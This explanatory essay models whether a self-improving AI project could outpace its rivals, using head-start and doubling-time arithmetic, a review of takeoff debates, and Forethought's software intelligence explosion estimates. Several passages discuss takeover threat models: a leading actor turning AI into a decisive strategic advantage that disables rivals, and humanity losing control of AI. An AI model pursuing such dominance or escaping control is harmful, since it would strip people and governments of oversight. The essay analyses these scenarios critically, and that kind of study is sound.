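# Why a Self-Improving AI System Might Pull Ahead of the Rest of the World: Head Starts and Doubling Times

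## What does it mean for a self-improving system to lead the rest of the world?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more to that research. AI companies already work this way to some degree. If several developers are improving their systems this way and one begins a few months ahead, it might keep that lead, lose it, or leave the others far behind. People who expect the last outcome usually reason from doubling times. A lead of a few months matters little when a technology doubles in power every ten years, but it matters a great deal when the technology doubles every few weeks.

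### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has an AI system that can write software and run experiments, and it puts many copies of that system to work on developing the next one. The copies suggest changes to the training method, write the code, and test the changes on a small scale. The company then combines the changes that helped, trains a new system on its largest computer cluster, tests it, and replaces the old system with it. The new system then begins the next round of research, which it does faster or better than the old one did.

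*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes this as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂ and AI₂ creates AI₃, and calls the length of each step the generation time. Training alone can take three months or more for a leading system, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), though developers can also keep improving a finished system with further training. Better software can go back into the research almost at once, but better chips take years because somebody has to manufacture them and build the data centres.

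One round of self-improvement may achieve very little. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, as an example of AI speeding up AI research. It found changes that cut the training time of large language models by 1%. The term "recursive self-improvement" doesn't imply any particular speed, since Ord uses it broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

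The human share of the work is shrinking, however. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems at Anthropic wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. AI systems still need people, though. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

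### The "system" is usually a project

In practice, a self-improving system is a whole project rather than a single program rewriting its own code. The project is a laboratory, company or state programme, together with its people, computers and AI systems. A program can't complete a round of self-improvement without chips, electricity, data and money, and at present it also needs engineers to decide what to train next.

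The project uses its computers both to train the successor and to run the AI researchers that design it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. A project's research strength would then depend much less on how many people it could hire and much more on how many chips it had and how well its software used them.

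### Head start, doubling time and lead ratio

Three quantities describe a lead:

- **Head start (H)** is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability.
- **Doubling time (D)** is the time in which a stated measure of capability doubles.
- **Lead ratio (R)** is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same date.

Under steady doubling R equals 2^(H/D), so a twelve-month head start with six-month doublings gives the leader four times the follower's capability.

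A head start and a doubling time belong in the formula together only if they refer to the same stated measure. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example of each. He judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the performance of US models seven to ten months older, which is a head start. He also guessed that better methods were making training about four times as efficient each year, which is a doubling time of six months. These two numbers should not be combined, because the head start refers to performance and the doubling time to cost. On cost, Amodei placed DeepSeek at or near the industry's usual trend.

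One common measure is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Amodei's rough guide is that a tenfold increase in training may separate an undergraduate's skill from a PhD's. On a logarithmic scale, a lead ratio of four in effective compute is about three-fifths of that step, and it doesn't mean that the leader's AI is four times as clever or useful.

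### Fast, ahead, dominant

People often run together three separate claims:

1. AI progress will be fast.
2. One project will be ahead.
3. The project that is ahead will dominate the others.

Progress could be fast everywhere at once if publications, products, departing staff and theft quickly carry each advance from one developer to the next. A project could also stay ahead for years in a field that moves slowly. A leader doesn't have to dominate, either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage, and leaders have often fallen short of it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives an example in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). The Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few nations, but there were always at least a few of them, and they kept each other in check.

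The head-start argument is meant to show that the first claim leads to the other two. If progress is fast enough, a rival a few months behind is far less capable, and the leader's advantage may be large enough to let it do as it likes. Ord writes that recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all contest more likely by widening the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and he counts this among its dangers.

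### From Good to Christiano

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good, a British mathematician, called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

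In Good's account machines pull ahead of people. He did not discuss whether one builder would pull ahead of another.

This question was central to a blog debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which repeatedly uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps nearly all of its advances to itself. It plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He doubted that a small team could outpace the large community of toolmakers on which progress normally depends, while Yudkowsky thought that AI could be an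 exception.

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "takeoff" for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to intelligence vastly beyond that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He expressed the rate of improvement as skilled design effort divided by the system's resistance to improvement, or "recalcitrance". During takeoff, a system may pass the "crossover", after which its improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from the people working on it.

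The speed of a takeoff affects who leads. A slow takeoff, which Bostrom considered improbable, leaves plenty of time for news to get out and for others to respond. In a moderate one, a small group might manage to keep its work secret. In a fast one, outsiders would hardly have time to react even if they heard. Still, Bostrom treated the steepness of the takeoff and the share of the world economy taking part in it as separate questions. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on his book, Katja Grace (2014) noted that before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

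By then Hanson's side of the dispute also had a weakness. He expected the first powerful AIs to be software copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual change, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. That version would already transform the economy and military power, so no project would introduce the more powerful AI into an otherwise unchanged world.

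Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano accepted that progress would be fast but doubted that it would come as a breakthrough inside one small group, though he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay that even if progress is continuous, one project might get far enough ahead to dominate.

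### The argument in present use

Amodei's 2025 essay applies the argument to policy, in defence of American controls on the export of AI chips to China. He wrote that both countries would have powerful AI if China could obtain millions of chips, but that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. Because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this "at least the possibility" and said it was unclear whether the one-sided situation would last. He was describing a lead held by a group of countries with several AI companies among them, and their head start would come from access to chips.

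Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, hedged less in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and that a lead of mere months could plausibly be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements of this kind and calls the view behind them the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. The argument is roughly that once AI takes over most or all of AI research, progress compounds, and whoever reaches that point first, even by a small margin, soon has a lead that nobody can close. The leader would then use its AI to develop military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable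 an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence. This would let it stop every rival AI programme, by threat or by force, and make its position permanent.

This assumes that the leader stays in control of its own AI. Believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine expect much the same pace of progress but think that humanity will lose control, so the leader would gain nothing by being first. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work people do without giving any one actor dominance over the rest. The paper's quotations are good evidence that influential people hold the dominance view, but not that small leads actually grow in this way.

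Chan and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, but that the spread of capabilities to others could also help preserve the balance of power.

### Two premises to watch

Everything in the doctrine about weapons comes after the lead has grown. The growth of the lead depends on two premises.

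One assumption behind the idea that a self-improving system could pull ahead is that its progress doubles quickly, and keeps doing so for long enough to matter. Chan and colleagues list possible obstacles: ideas that become harder to find, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps such as long training runs that take time however capable the researchers are. The evidence on computing power is especially unsettled. Whitfill and Wu studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two versions of their economic model. In one, extra research labour can readily make up for scarce computing power. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, it hardly can.

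The other premise is that someone starts well ahead and stays there. Fast doubling multiplies a head start but can't create one, because two level projects have a lead ratio of 1 however quickly both improve. The head start also has to last as progress speeds up. A project that is twelve months ahead, with capability doubling every six months, has four times its rival's capability. If AI cuts the doubling time to three months but also lets the rival reach the leader's current level in six months instead of twelve, the leader still has only four times its rival's capability.

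## How does a head start become a large advantage under steady doubling?

The formula R = 2^(H/D) needs only two ingredients: capability doubles at a fixed interval, and the follower retraces the leader's path some months later. Let C₀ be the leader's capability when the clock starts, and C(t) its capability t months afterwards. If capability doubles every D months, then

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D)

The exponent t/D is the number of doublings so far. With a six-month doubling time, a system that scores 100 today will score 200 in six months, 400 in a year and 800 in eighteen months.

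The follower reaches any given level H months after the leader, so its capability today is whatever the leader had H months ago:

C(t − H) = C₀ × 2^((t − H)/D)

Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives

R = 2^(t/D) ÷ 2^((t − H)/D) = 2^(H/D)

C₀ and t both cancel. How advanced the leader is and how long the race has been running make no difference to the ratio, which depends only on how many doublings fit into the head start. A project six months ahead would have these advantages:

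| Doubling time (D) | Doublings in six months (H/D) | Lead ratio (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 3 | 8 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |
| 2 weeks | 13 | about 8,000 |

The head start is the same in every row. With two-year doublings, the follower has 84% of the leader's capability, and customers might not notice the difference. With two-week doublings, the follower has about one eight-thousandth of the leader's capability.

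*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an extreme case in which the nearest competitor is "only seven days behind" and that gap becomes a technological gulf. Under steady doubling, a seven-day lead gives a twofold advantage if capability doubles every week and a 128-fold advantage if it doubles every day. For a thousandfold advantage, capability would have to double about every 17 hours. Yudkowsky's scenario has a late spike in growth rather than a steady rate, but the arithmetic gives an idea of how fast that spike would have to be.

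He also warned that exponential growth can be slow. He cited productivity growth of 0.75% a year for developed countries in the twentieth century. That growth is exponential, but its doubling time is about 93 years. At that rate, a six-month lead gives an advantage of less than half a percent.

The derivation depends on four assumptions:

1. Both projects move along one curve, so the follower passes through the leader's levels in the same order and at the same pace.
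2. The doubling time stays constant.
3. The head start lasts. The leader doesn't stall, and the follower doesn't find extra money or chips.
4. The follower doesn't copy the leader's work.

Copying complicates even the measurement of the head start, H. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development and separates calendar lag from catch-up time. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped. The two are equal if both developers follow the same curve and there is no copying. In the paper's main scenario, the lag is six months but the catch-up time is twelve, because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances, and this help fades as the gap closes. These figures are scenario assumptions, not measurements. Still, anyone who reads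 a lag off a chart of past results and uses it as H is assuming that the follower could have covered the same ground alone.

### The leader gets further ahead, but not in proportion

If the leader and the follower have the same doubling time, the ratio between their capabilities never changes. Suppose the leader scores 200, the follower scores 100, and both double every six months. Three years later they score 12,800 and 6,400. The difference has grown from 100 points to 6,400, but the follower still has half the leader's capability and still needs six months to reach the leader's present level.

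Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the same result for national economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times as large a century later.

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, published by AI Impacts, described projects that keep some of their discoveries secret and concluded that the gap between the leader and the runner-up would grow. He later corrected the essay in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), where he wrote that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time.

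In his corrected model, a project finds new ideas in proportion to the ideas it already has, and nobody shares any. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and each adds 10% a month. In the first month the leader finds 20 and the follower 10. After a year they have about 628 and 314. The lead in ideas has tripled, but the follower is still just over seven months behind. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

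The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues report it, holds that the leader's gap can only grow, and at an ever faster pace. Under steady doubling, the difference in capability does grow this way, but the ratio and the delay stay the same. If disabling a rival's defences took a margin of 5,000 points, the leader in the example above would have that margin within three years without ever doubling faster than its rival. But waiting doesn't help the leader if the outcome depends on how many times stronger one side is, or on how many months the other side needs to respond.

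Investment works the same way. At a return of 7% a year, money doubles in about ten years, so someone who invests ten years before a neighbour invests the same amount will always have about twice as much. Katja Grace asked her reading group why people expect intelligence to explode when they expect invested money to grow steadily. One participant replied that improving one's own mind is an entirely new field of investment, and that modern growth would also look explosive to someone from a premodern economy. That is a reason to expect a shorter doubling time, but not to expect the first investor to pull away from the second once both have access to the new field.

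### When the ratio does widen

For the ratio to widen while both doubling times stay constant, the leader's has to be shorter than the follower's. If the leader doubles every D₁ months and the follower every D₂, and the ratio starts at R₀, then

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(t/D₁ − t/D₂)

The ratio R now grows exponentially. Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's capability and doubles every four months, while the follower doubles every six. In a year the leader doubles three times and the follower twice, so R doubles every year, reaching 4 after one year, 8 after two and 16 after three. The follower's delay also grows, from six months at the start to twelve after one year and eighteen after two.

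Most of the leader's advantage in this example comes from the difference in growth rates, not the initial head start. If the two projects had started level, the ratio would still have reached 8 after three years. Anyone who argues that one project will leave the rest behind therefore has to explain why it would keep improving faster. It might have better ideas or more computing power, for example, but being first doesn't automatically make a project improve faster.

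The same formula describes catching up. Yudkowsky gives growth rates of about 8% a year for China and 3% for Australia, and at those rates the Chinese economy doubles relative to the Australian one about every 15 years. He uses the comparison to explain why the country with the most knowledge isn't moving further and further ahead of the runner-up. Knowledge crosses borders, he argues, so a country like China can easily import what others have already discovered. That may well be right, but even if knowledge stayed within borders, the ratio between the leader and the runner-up would widen only if the leader grew at a higher rate or growth were faster than exponential.

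A lead ratio also rises when everyone's doubling time falls while the follower stays the same number of months behind. This corresponds to moving down the table above.

### Small errors in the doubling time

Halving the doubling time, D, squares the lead ratio because D is in the denominator of the exponent. With a six-month head start, the lead ratio is 8 if the doubling time is two months and 64 if it is one month. A forecaster who expected two-month doublings would therefore underestimate the leader's advantage by a factor of eight if each doubling took only one month.

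An error in D changes the calculated ratio more when progress is faster. If D is really 24 months, an estimate that is 10% too high or too low gives a ratio between 1.17 and 1.21, which is close enough for most purposes. If D is really one month, the same 10% error gives anything from 44 to 102. For small errors, the percentage error in R is roughly the percentage error in D multiplied by the natural logarithm of R, so the estimate is least reliable when the advantage is largest. The last row of the table is an example. A doubling time of two weeks gives a ratio of about 8,000, but half a month, which is only about a day longer, gives about 4,000.

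Errors in estimating the head start, H, matter too. If capability doubles every month and a rival turns out to be seven months behind instead of six, the leader's advantage is twice as large as estimated.

Nobody can know the doubling time of a future research process to within 10%, so a precise lead ratio for a very fast takeoff means little. If a forecaster can say only that doublings will take between one and three months, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of between 4 and 64. Giving that range, or saying that the leader will be two to six doublings ahead, is more informative than picking a number in the middle.

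### What is doubling?

Effective compute is a convenient measure because it can double many times, but people care about it for what it produces. Suppose that useful output grows only as C to the power e. The leader's advantage in output is then R to the power e, or

2^(eH/D)

With a six-month head start and one-month doublings, the leader has 64 times the follower's effective compute. If e is 0.5, the leader produces only 8 times as much as the follower, because output doubles every D/e months, which here is every two months.

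Gan assumes an exponent of one half for the effect of computing power on research, without estimating it. A project that quadruples its research computing power therefore only doubles its pace of research at a given level of capability. Computing power in the model doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every twelve. The exponent applies to physical computing power, because Gan counts the help that researchers get from better AI separately.

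*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a more detailed guess. It supposes that AI systems already match top human researchers, and asks what ten times the effective compute would add. One plausible use would be to run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and doing better work. The extra copies and speed together give 3.75 times the labour, which implies that labour grows as effective compute raised to the power of about 0.57. A 64-fold lead in effective compute would then give about 11 times the labour.

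The improvement in the quality of work is harder to quantify. Redwood Research estimates it at roughly 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession for each tenfold increase, partly because GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on exams designed for people. A 64-fold lead would therefore add about two standard deviations. There is no fixed rate for converting standard deviations into numbers of workers, and the best AI researchers seem to get far more done than typical ones, so an 11-fold advantage in labour could be a serious underestimate. Redwood describes the figures in its post as speculative.

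The exponent e could exceed 1, because a better algorithm may provide both more AI workers and better ones. In an Alignment Forum discussion involving the user deep, one participant suggested that labour efficiency rises roughly as the square of algorithmic efficiency. If e is 2, a 64-fold lead becomes a 4,096-fold one. This suggestion was a rough judgement in a comment and deserves little weight as evidence, but the size of the lead depends heavily on e, which nobody has measured well.

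Capability may also not follow a power law. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), exponential growth in effective compute could produce exponential growth in capabilities, linear growth, or anything in between. In the linear case, each doubling of effective compute adds one step of capability, so a leader that is six doublings ahead stays six steps ahead. When the follower has climbed 10 steps, the leader has climbed 16, which is 60% more, but when the follower has climbed 60, the leader has climbed 66, which is only 10% more. Two people could therefore agree on H, D and the 64-fold lead in effective compute, and still disagree about whether the leader was becoming more or less dominant.

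| How useful output depends on effective compute | Advantage from a 64-fold lead |
|---|---|
| Power of 0.5, as in Gan's research model | 8 times |
| Power of 0.57, Redwood Research's copies and speed alone | about 11 times |
| In direct proportion | 64 times |
| Power of 2, the forum suggestion | 4,096 times |
| One step per doubling | 6 steps |

Economic output behaves differently, because AI produces only part of it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and notes that the AI part could grow for a long time before it had much effect on the total. Suppose two countries each produce 99 units without AI. The follower's AI sector produces 1 unit, the leader's produces 2, and both sectors double every six months. The leader's total output is 1% larger today, 39% larger in three years and 91% larger in five.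 Someone watching only GDP would think the leader was pulling away, even though its AI sector was exactly twice the size of the follower's the whole time.

GDP can also understate an advantage. In an essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that a country 30 years ahead of everybody else during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world, and that if progress were ten times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough. The formula supports this conversion, since H and D shrink by the same factor and H/D stays the same. But according to Forethought, countries have typically doubled their output in 30 years in recent history, and at that rate a 30-year lead is only a twofold lead in output. Kokotajlo was thinking of weapons. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If that is a fair guide, an actor with twice the output of its rivals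 could have many times their fighting power.

### Would self-improvement shorten the doubling time?

The large ratios in the first table need doubling times of a month or less. In 2012 John Maxwell, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued in *Why AI may not foom* that self-improvement alone might not produce such short doubling times. When an AI becomes as good at AI research as all the world's AI researchers put together, it should progress as fast as they do. Their progress has not been explosive, so the AI's won't be either, at least at that point.

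In Maxwell's model, the AI's software improves exponentially, at a rate proportional to its present quality, to the hardware it runs on, and to how easy improvements are to find. To estimate the growth rate, he supposed that AI research began in 2000 and that an AI would match the whole field in 2080. The software would then embody 80 years of the field's work and gain one more year of work per year, which is growth of 1/80, or 1.25%, a year. Maxwell gives the doubling time as around 58 years, though the exact figure is about 55. At that growth rate, a project with a six-month head start would be 0.6% ahead.

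Maxwell's estimate of the doubling time is much weaker than the argument behind it. A commenter objected that the starting date is arbitrary, since the ancient Greeks discovered some of the mathematics and logic that AI needs. Counting from the field's founding workshop in 1956 would lengthen the doubling time to 86 years, and counting from 2070 would shorten it to seven. Maxwell also assumes that each past year of research added the same amount to the software, but measured progress has been closer to exponential. If Amodei's guess about training efficiency is right, human researchers have been doubling it every six months, and by Maxwell's reasoning an AI that equalled them would do the same.

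His main point still holds. The doubling time does not change just because an AI has caught up with the field. If progress speeds up, that is because the AI's labour adds to the researchers' own, or because the AI goes on to surpass them.

More hardware is the obvious way to exceed them, and in Maxwell's model twice the hardware means twice the rate of improvement. A hundred times the research labour would then cut a six-month doubling time to less than two days. Commenters on the essay doubted that more hardware would speed up improvement that much. One wrote that a chicken's brain sped up 10,000 times would not be a superhuman intelligence. Another pointed out that for some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, doubling the hardware may let a program handle only one more city. If research speed instead rose with the square root of labour (an exponent of 0.5),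 a hundred times the labour would make research ten times as fast and cut the doubling time to about 18 days. A six-month lead would then amount to about a thousandfold advantage.

At two-day doublings, the same lead would produce a lead ratio of more than 2^90, a number with 28 digits. No real process doubles 90 times without something changing, so the formula stops being informative well before that point. One commenter noted that a program running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. If both projects reach the same ceiling, the follower gets there H months after the leader, and the lead ratio falls back to 1.

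Maxwell's essay also gives the condition for a constant doubling time. The possible improvements can be sorted into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. An AI that has completed one tier works twice as fast on the next, so the doubling time stays constant only if each tier contains exactly twice as much work as the one before. If the first tier contains 100 units of work and the second contains 200, both take the same time. If the second contains 300, it takes 1.5 times as long as the first, and progress slows down. If it contains 150, it takes three-quarters as long, and progress speeds up.

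## What happens to a lead when growth is not exponential?

When each doubling takes less time than the last, more and more doublings fit into the same head start, and the lead ratio rises. When each doubling takes longer, the ratio falls. A single equation describes both cases:

dC/dt = k × C^p

Here dC/dt is the rate at which a project's capability C rises, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how much a project speeds up as it becomes more capable. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. The doubling time stays constant if p = 1, halves with each doubling if p = 2, and grows by 41% with each doubling if p = 0.5.

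Suppose both projects follow this equation with the same k and p, and neither copies the other. The follower still retraces the leader's path H months later, and only the shape of the path is different.

### How the lead ratio changes

With p = 1, growth is exponential and R stays at 2^(H/D).

With p above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the doubling time shrinks so fast that the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. If T is that date for the leader, then

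C(t) = [(p − 1) × k × (T − t)]^(−1/(p − 1))

The follower's curve would reach infinity H months later, at T + H. Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's cancels the constants and leaves

R = ((T + H − t) / (T − t))^(1/(p − 1))

With a three-month head start and p = 2, the lead develops like this:

| Time left before T | Length of the leader's next doubling | Lead ratio (R) |
|---|---|---|
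| 12 months | 6 months | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 4 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 14 |

The follower is three months behind in every row. A year before T, an observer might think the two projects were nearly level, and most of the gap opens in the last few weeks. At T the formula gives an infinite lead, so the equation must stop describing the real process before then.

A smaller p makes the exponent 1/(p − 1) larger. With p = 1.5, every ratio in the table is squared, so the lead a month before T is 16 instead of 4. Weaker feedback doesn't produce bigger leads, though, because a month from T, a project with p = 1.5 is already growing twice as fast as one with p = 2.

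With p below 1, growth never blows up and the ratio falls towards 1. If t is the time since the leader started from nothing, then

R = (t / (t − H))^(1/(1 − p))

With p = 0.5, capability grows as the square of time. A leader with a three-month head start has four times the follower's capability six months after the leader starts, 1.8 times after a year and 1.1 times after five years. The absolute gap still keeps growing. If capability equals the number of months squared, the gap is 27 points after six months and 351 after five years.

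A ceiling also eventually removes the lead, whatever the growth was like before. Ord models one by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels all further growth, which turns an exponential into an S-shaped curve. Suppose capability doubles every month while it is far below the ceiling, and the leader is three months ahead. The lead ratio starts at 8 and falls to 4.5 when the leader reaches half the ceiling, 1.8 three months later and 1.1 three months after that.

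This assumes that both projects have the same ceiling. The limits Ord lists include hardware, training data, the type of algorithm, and flaws in the AI that started the process, and projects could differ in all of these. If the ceilings differ, the ratio between the projects' capabilities settles at the ratio between their ceilings. A follower whose ceiling is twice as high ends up with twice the leader's capability, despite starting later.

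### Does a project speed up because of its own AI or everyone's?

So far each project has sped up because of its own capability, which keeps the lag in months fixed while R grows.

Now suppose that research speeds up because of tools that every project can use from the same date, for example by renting the best available AI model. The growth rate g then depends on the date and not on who is doing the research:

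dC/dt = g(t) × C

Between any two dates, both projects multiply their capability by the same factor. R therefore stays fixed. The lag is the time the leader took to grow by that factor R, and it gets shorter as growth gets faster. If the doubling time D has been steady for long enough to cover the lag, then

H = D × log₂(R)

This is the head-start formula rearranged, but now R is the constant and H changes. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead with six-month doublings, and the doubling time then falls to one month and stays there:

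| Cause of the acceleration | Lag afterwards | Lead ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Each project's own capability | 6 months | 64 |
| Tools available to everyone | 1 month | 2 |

The first row applies if a laboratory keeps its best AI researchers to itself, and the second if everybody can rent them. Two people could therefore agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about which row applies. Ord's warning that self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind holds only to the extent that the improvement stays inside the leading project.

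If a project's growth rate is proportional to its own capability raised to the power a, and all other causes of growth are shared, a leader with R times the follower's capability grows R^a times as fast. A leader with twice the follower's capability therefore grows twice as fast if a is 1, but only 3.5% faster if a is 0.05.

### What determines p?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) approaches this question through the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever put into it doubles. In the paper's model, if r is above 1, AI progress accelerates through better software alone, with hardware held fixed. The paper calls this a software intelligence explosion. In terms of Maxwell's tiers, r is above 1 when each tier contains less than twice as much work as the one before.

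In one of the paper's examples, the first doubling takes two months and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before it. The doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to eight months.

Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts 30 days. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still adds up to about a 30-fold improvement in under a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

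People can estimate r before AI takes over the research, by comparing the growth of research effort with the improvement it produced. The research group Epoch AI put r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. None of these fields closely resembles frontier AI.

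Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusts it five times. It doubles the figure to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raises it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to find new techniques for, and to 1.2 because software would be nearer its limits. The adjustments nearly cancel, but each is a judgement, and a small change to one could bring the result below 1. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

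The same model gives a value for p. It has three parameters:

- **α** is the share of research output that depends on labour, with the rest depending on compute for experiments.
- **λ** allows for duplicated work when many researchers work at once.
- **β** describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is proportional to the quality of the software, S. With compute constant,

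dS/dt is proportional to S^(1 + λα − β)

so p = 1 + λα − β, and r = λα/β. Forethought's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. They give r = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 and p = 1.05.

With a p of 1.05, growth accelerates very gently. Each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, so the doubling time halves only after 20 doublings. A leader with twice the follower's software would grow 3.5% faster.

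### The jump when AI takes over

Most of the speed in Forethought's simulations comes from a jump at the start. The scenario begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times the labour. In the simple economic model, this makes software progress about 15 times as fast, because some work is duplicated and compute is limited. Surveys of AI researchers implied figures of 10 and 28. After allowing for the easy improvements that earlier AI would already have found, Forethought uses a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

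A jump like this can greatly widen a lead even if p is close to 1. Forethought assumes that software, measured by the amount of research labour it can supply, has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts this to about 11 days. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader automates its research, and so has half the leader's software. By the time the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader's software has doubled about eight times, and the lead ratio is about 256. If the rival could instead rent the leader's AI researchers from the first day, and had the compute to run as many of them, the ratio would stay at 2.

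The simulations randomly draw values for the speed-up, the distance to the ceiling, the penalty for parallel work and r from ranges like these. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. Reaching the three-year mark required a thousandfold increase in effective compute from software alone.

Forethought estimates that software could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. Thirty years of progress at recent rates would take 30 factors of ten, so by this estimate it could not happen in one year. The simulations also lower r steadily as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance, so in the median case progress begins to slow down after about two of eleven factors of ten.

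The estimate of the ceiling is partly guesswork. It adds up possible gains over human learning, such as better data and faster communication between copies, and Forethought calls it a massive uncertainty. A lower ceiling would shorten how long the leader has a large advantage. Forethought says it does not put much faith in the specific probabilities, which are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

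### Is compute for experiments a bottleneck?

Even a million AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. In Forethought's model, labour accounts for half of research output. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the share at about a third, based on how AI companies divide their research spending between compute and staff. With Forethought's other median values, that change lowers λα from 0.3 to 0.2 and p from 1.05 to 0.95, so progress would gradually slow down instead of speeding up.

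Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth in compute and staff since late 2022. Their figures give an r of about 0.96 if both inputs keep growing, and a third of that if only labour grows. They point out that the estimate leaves out ideas from outside the company. Counting academic research might raise r, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies.

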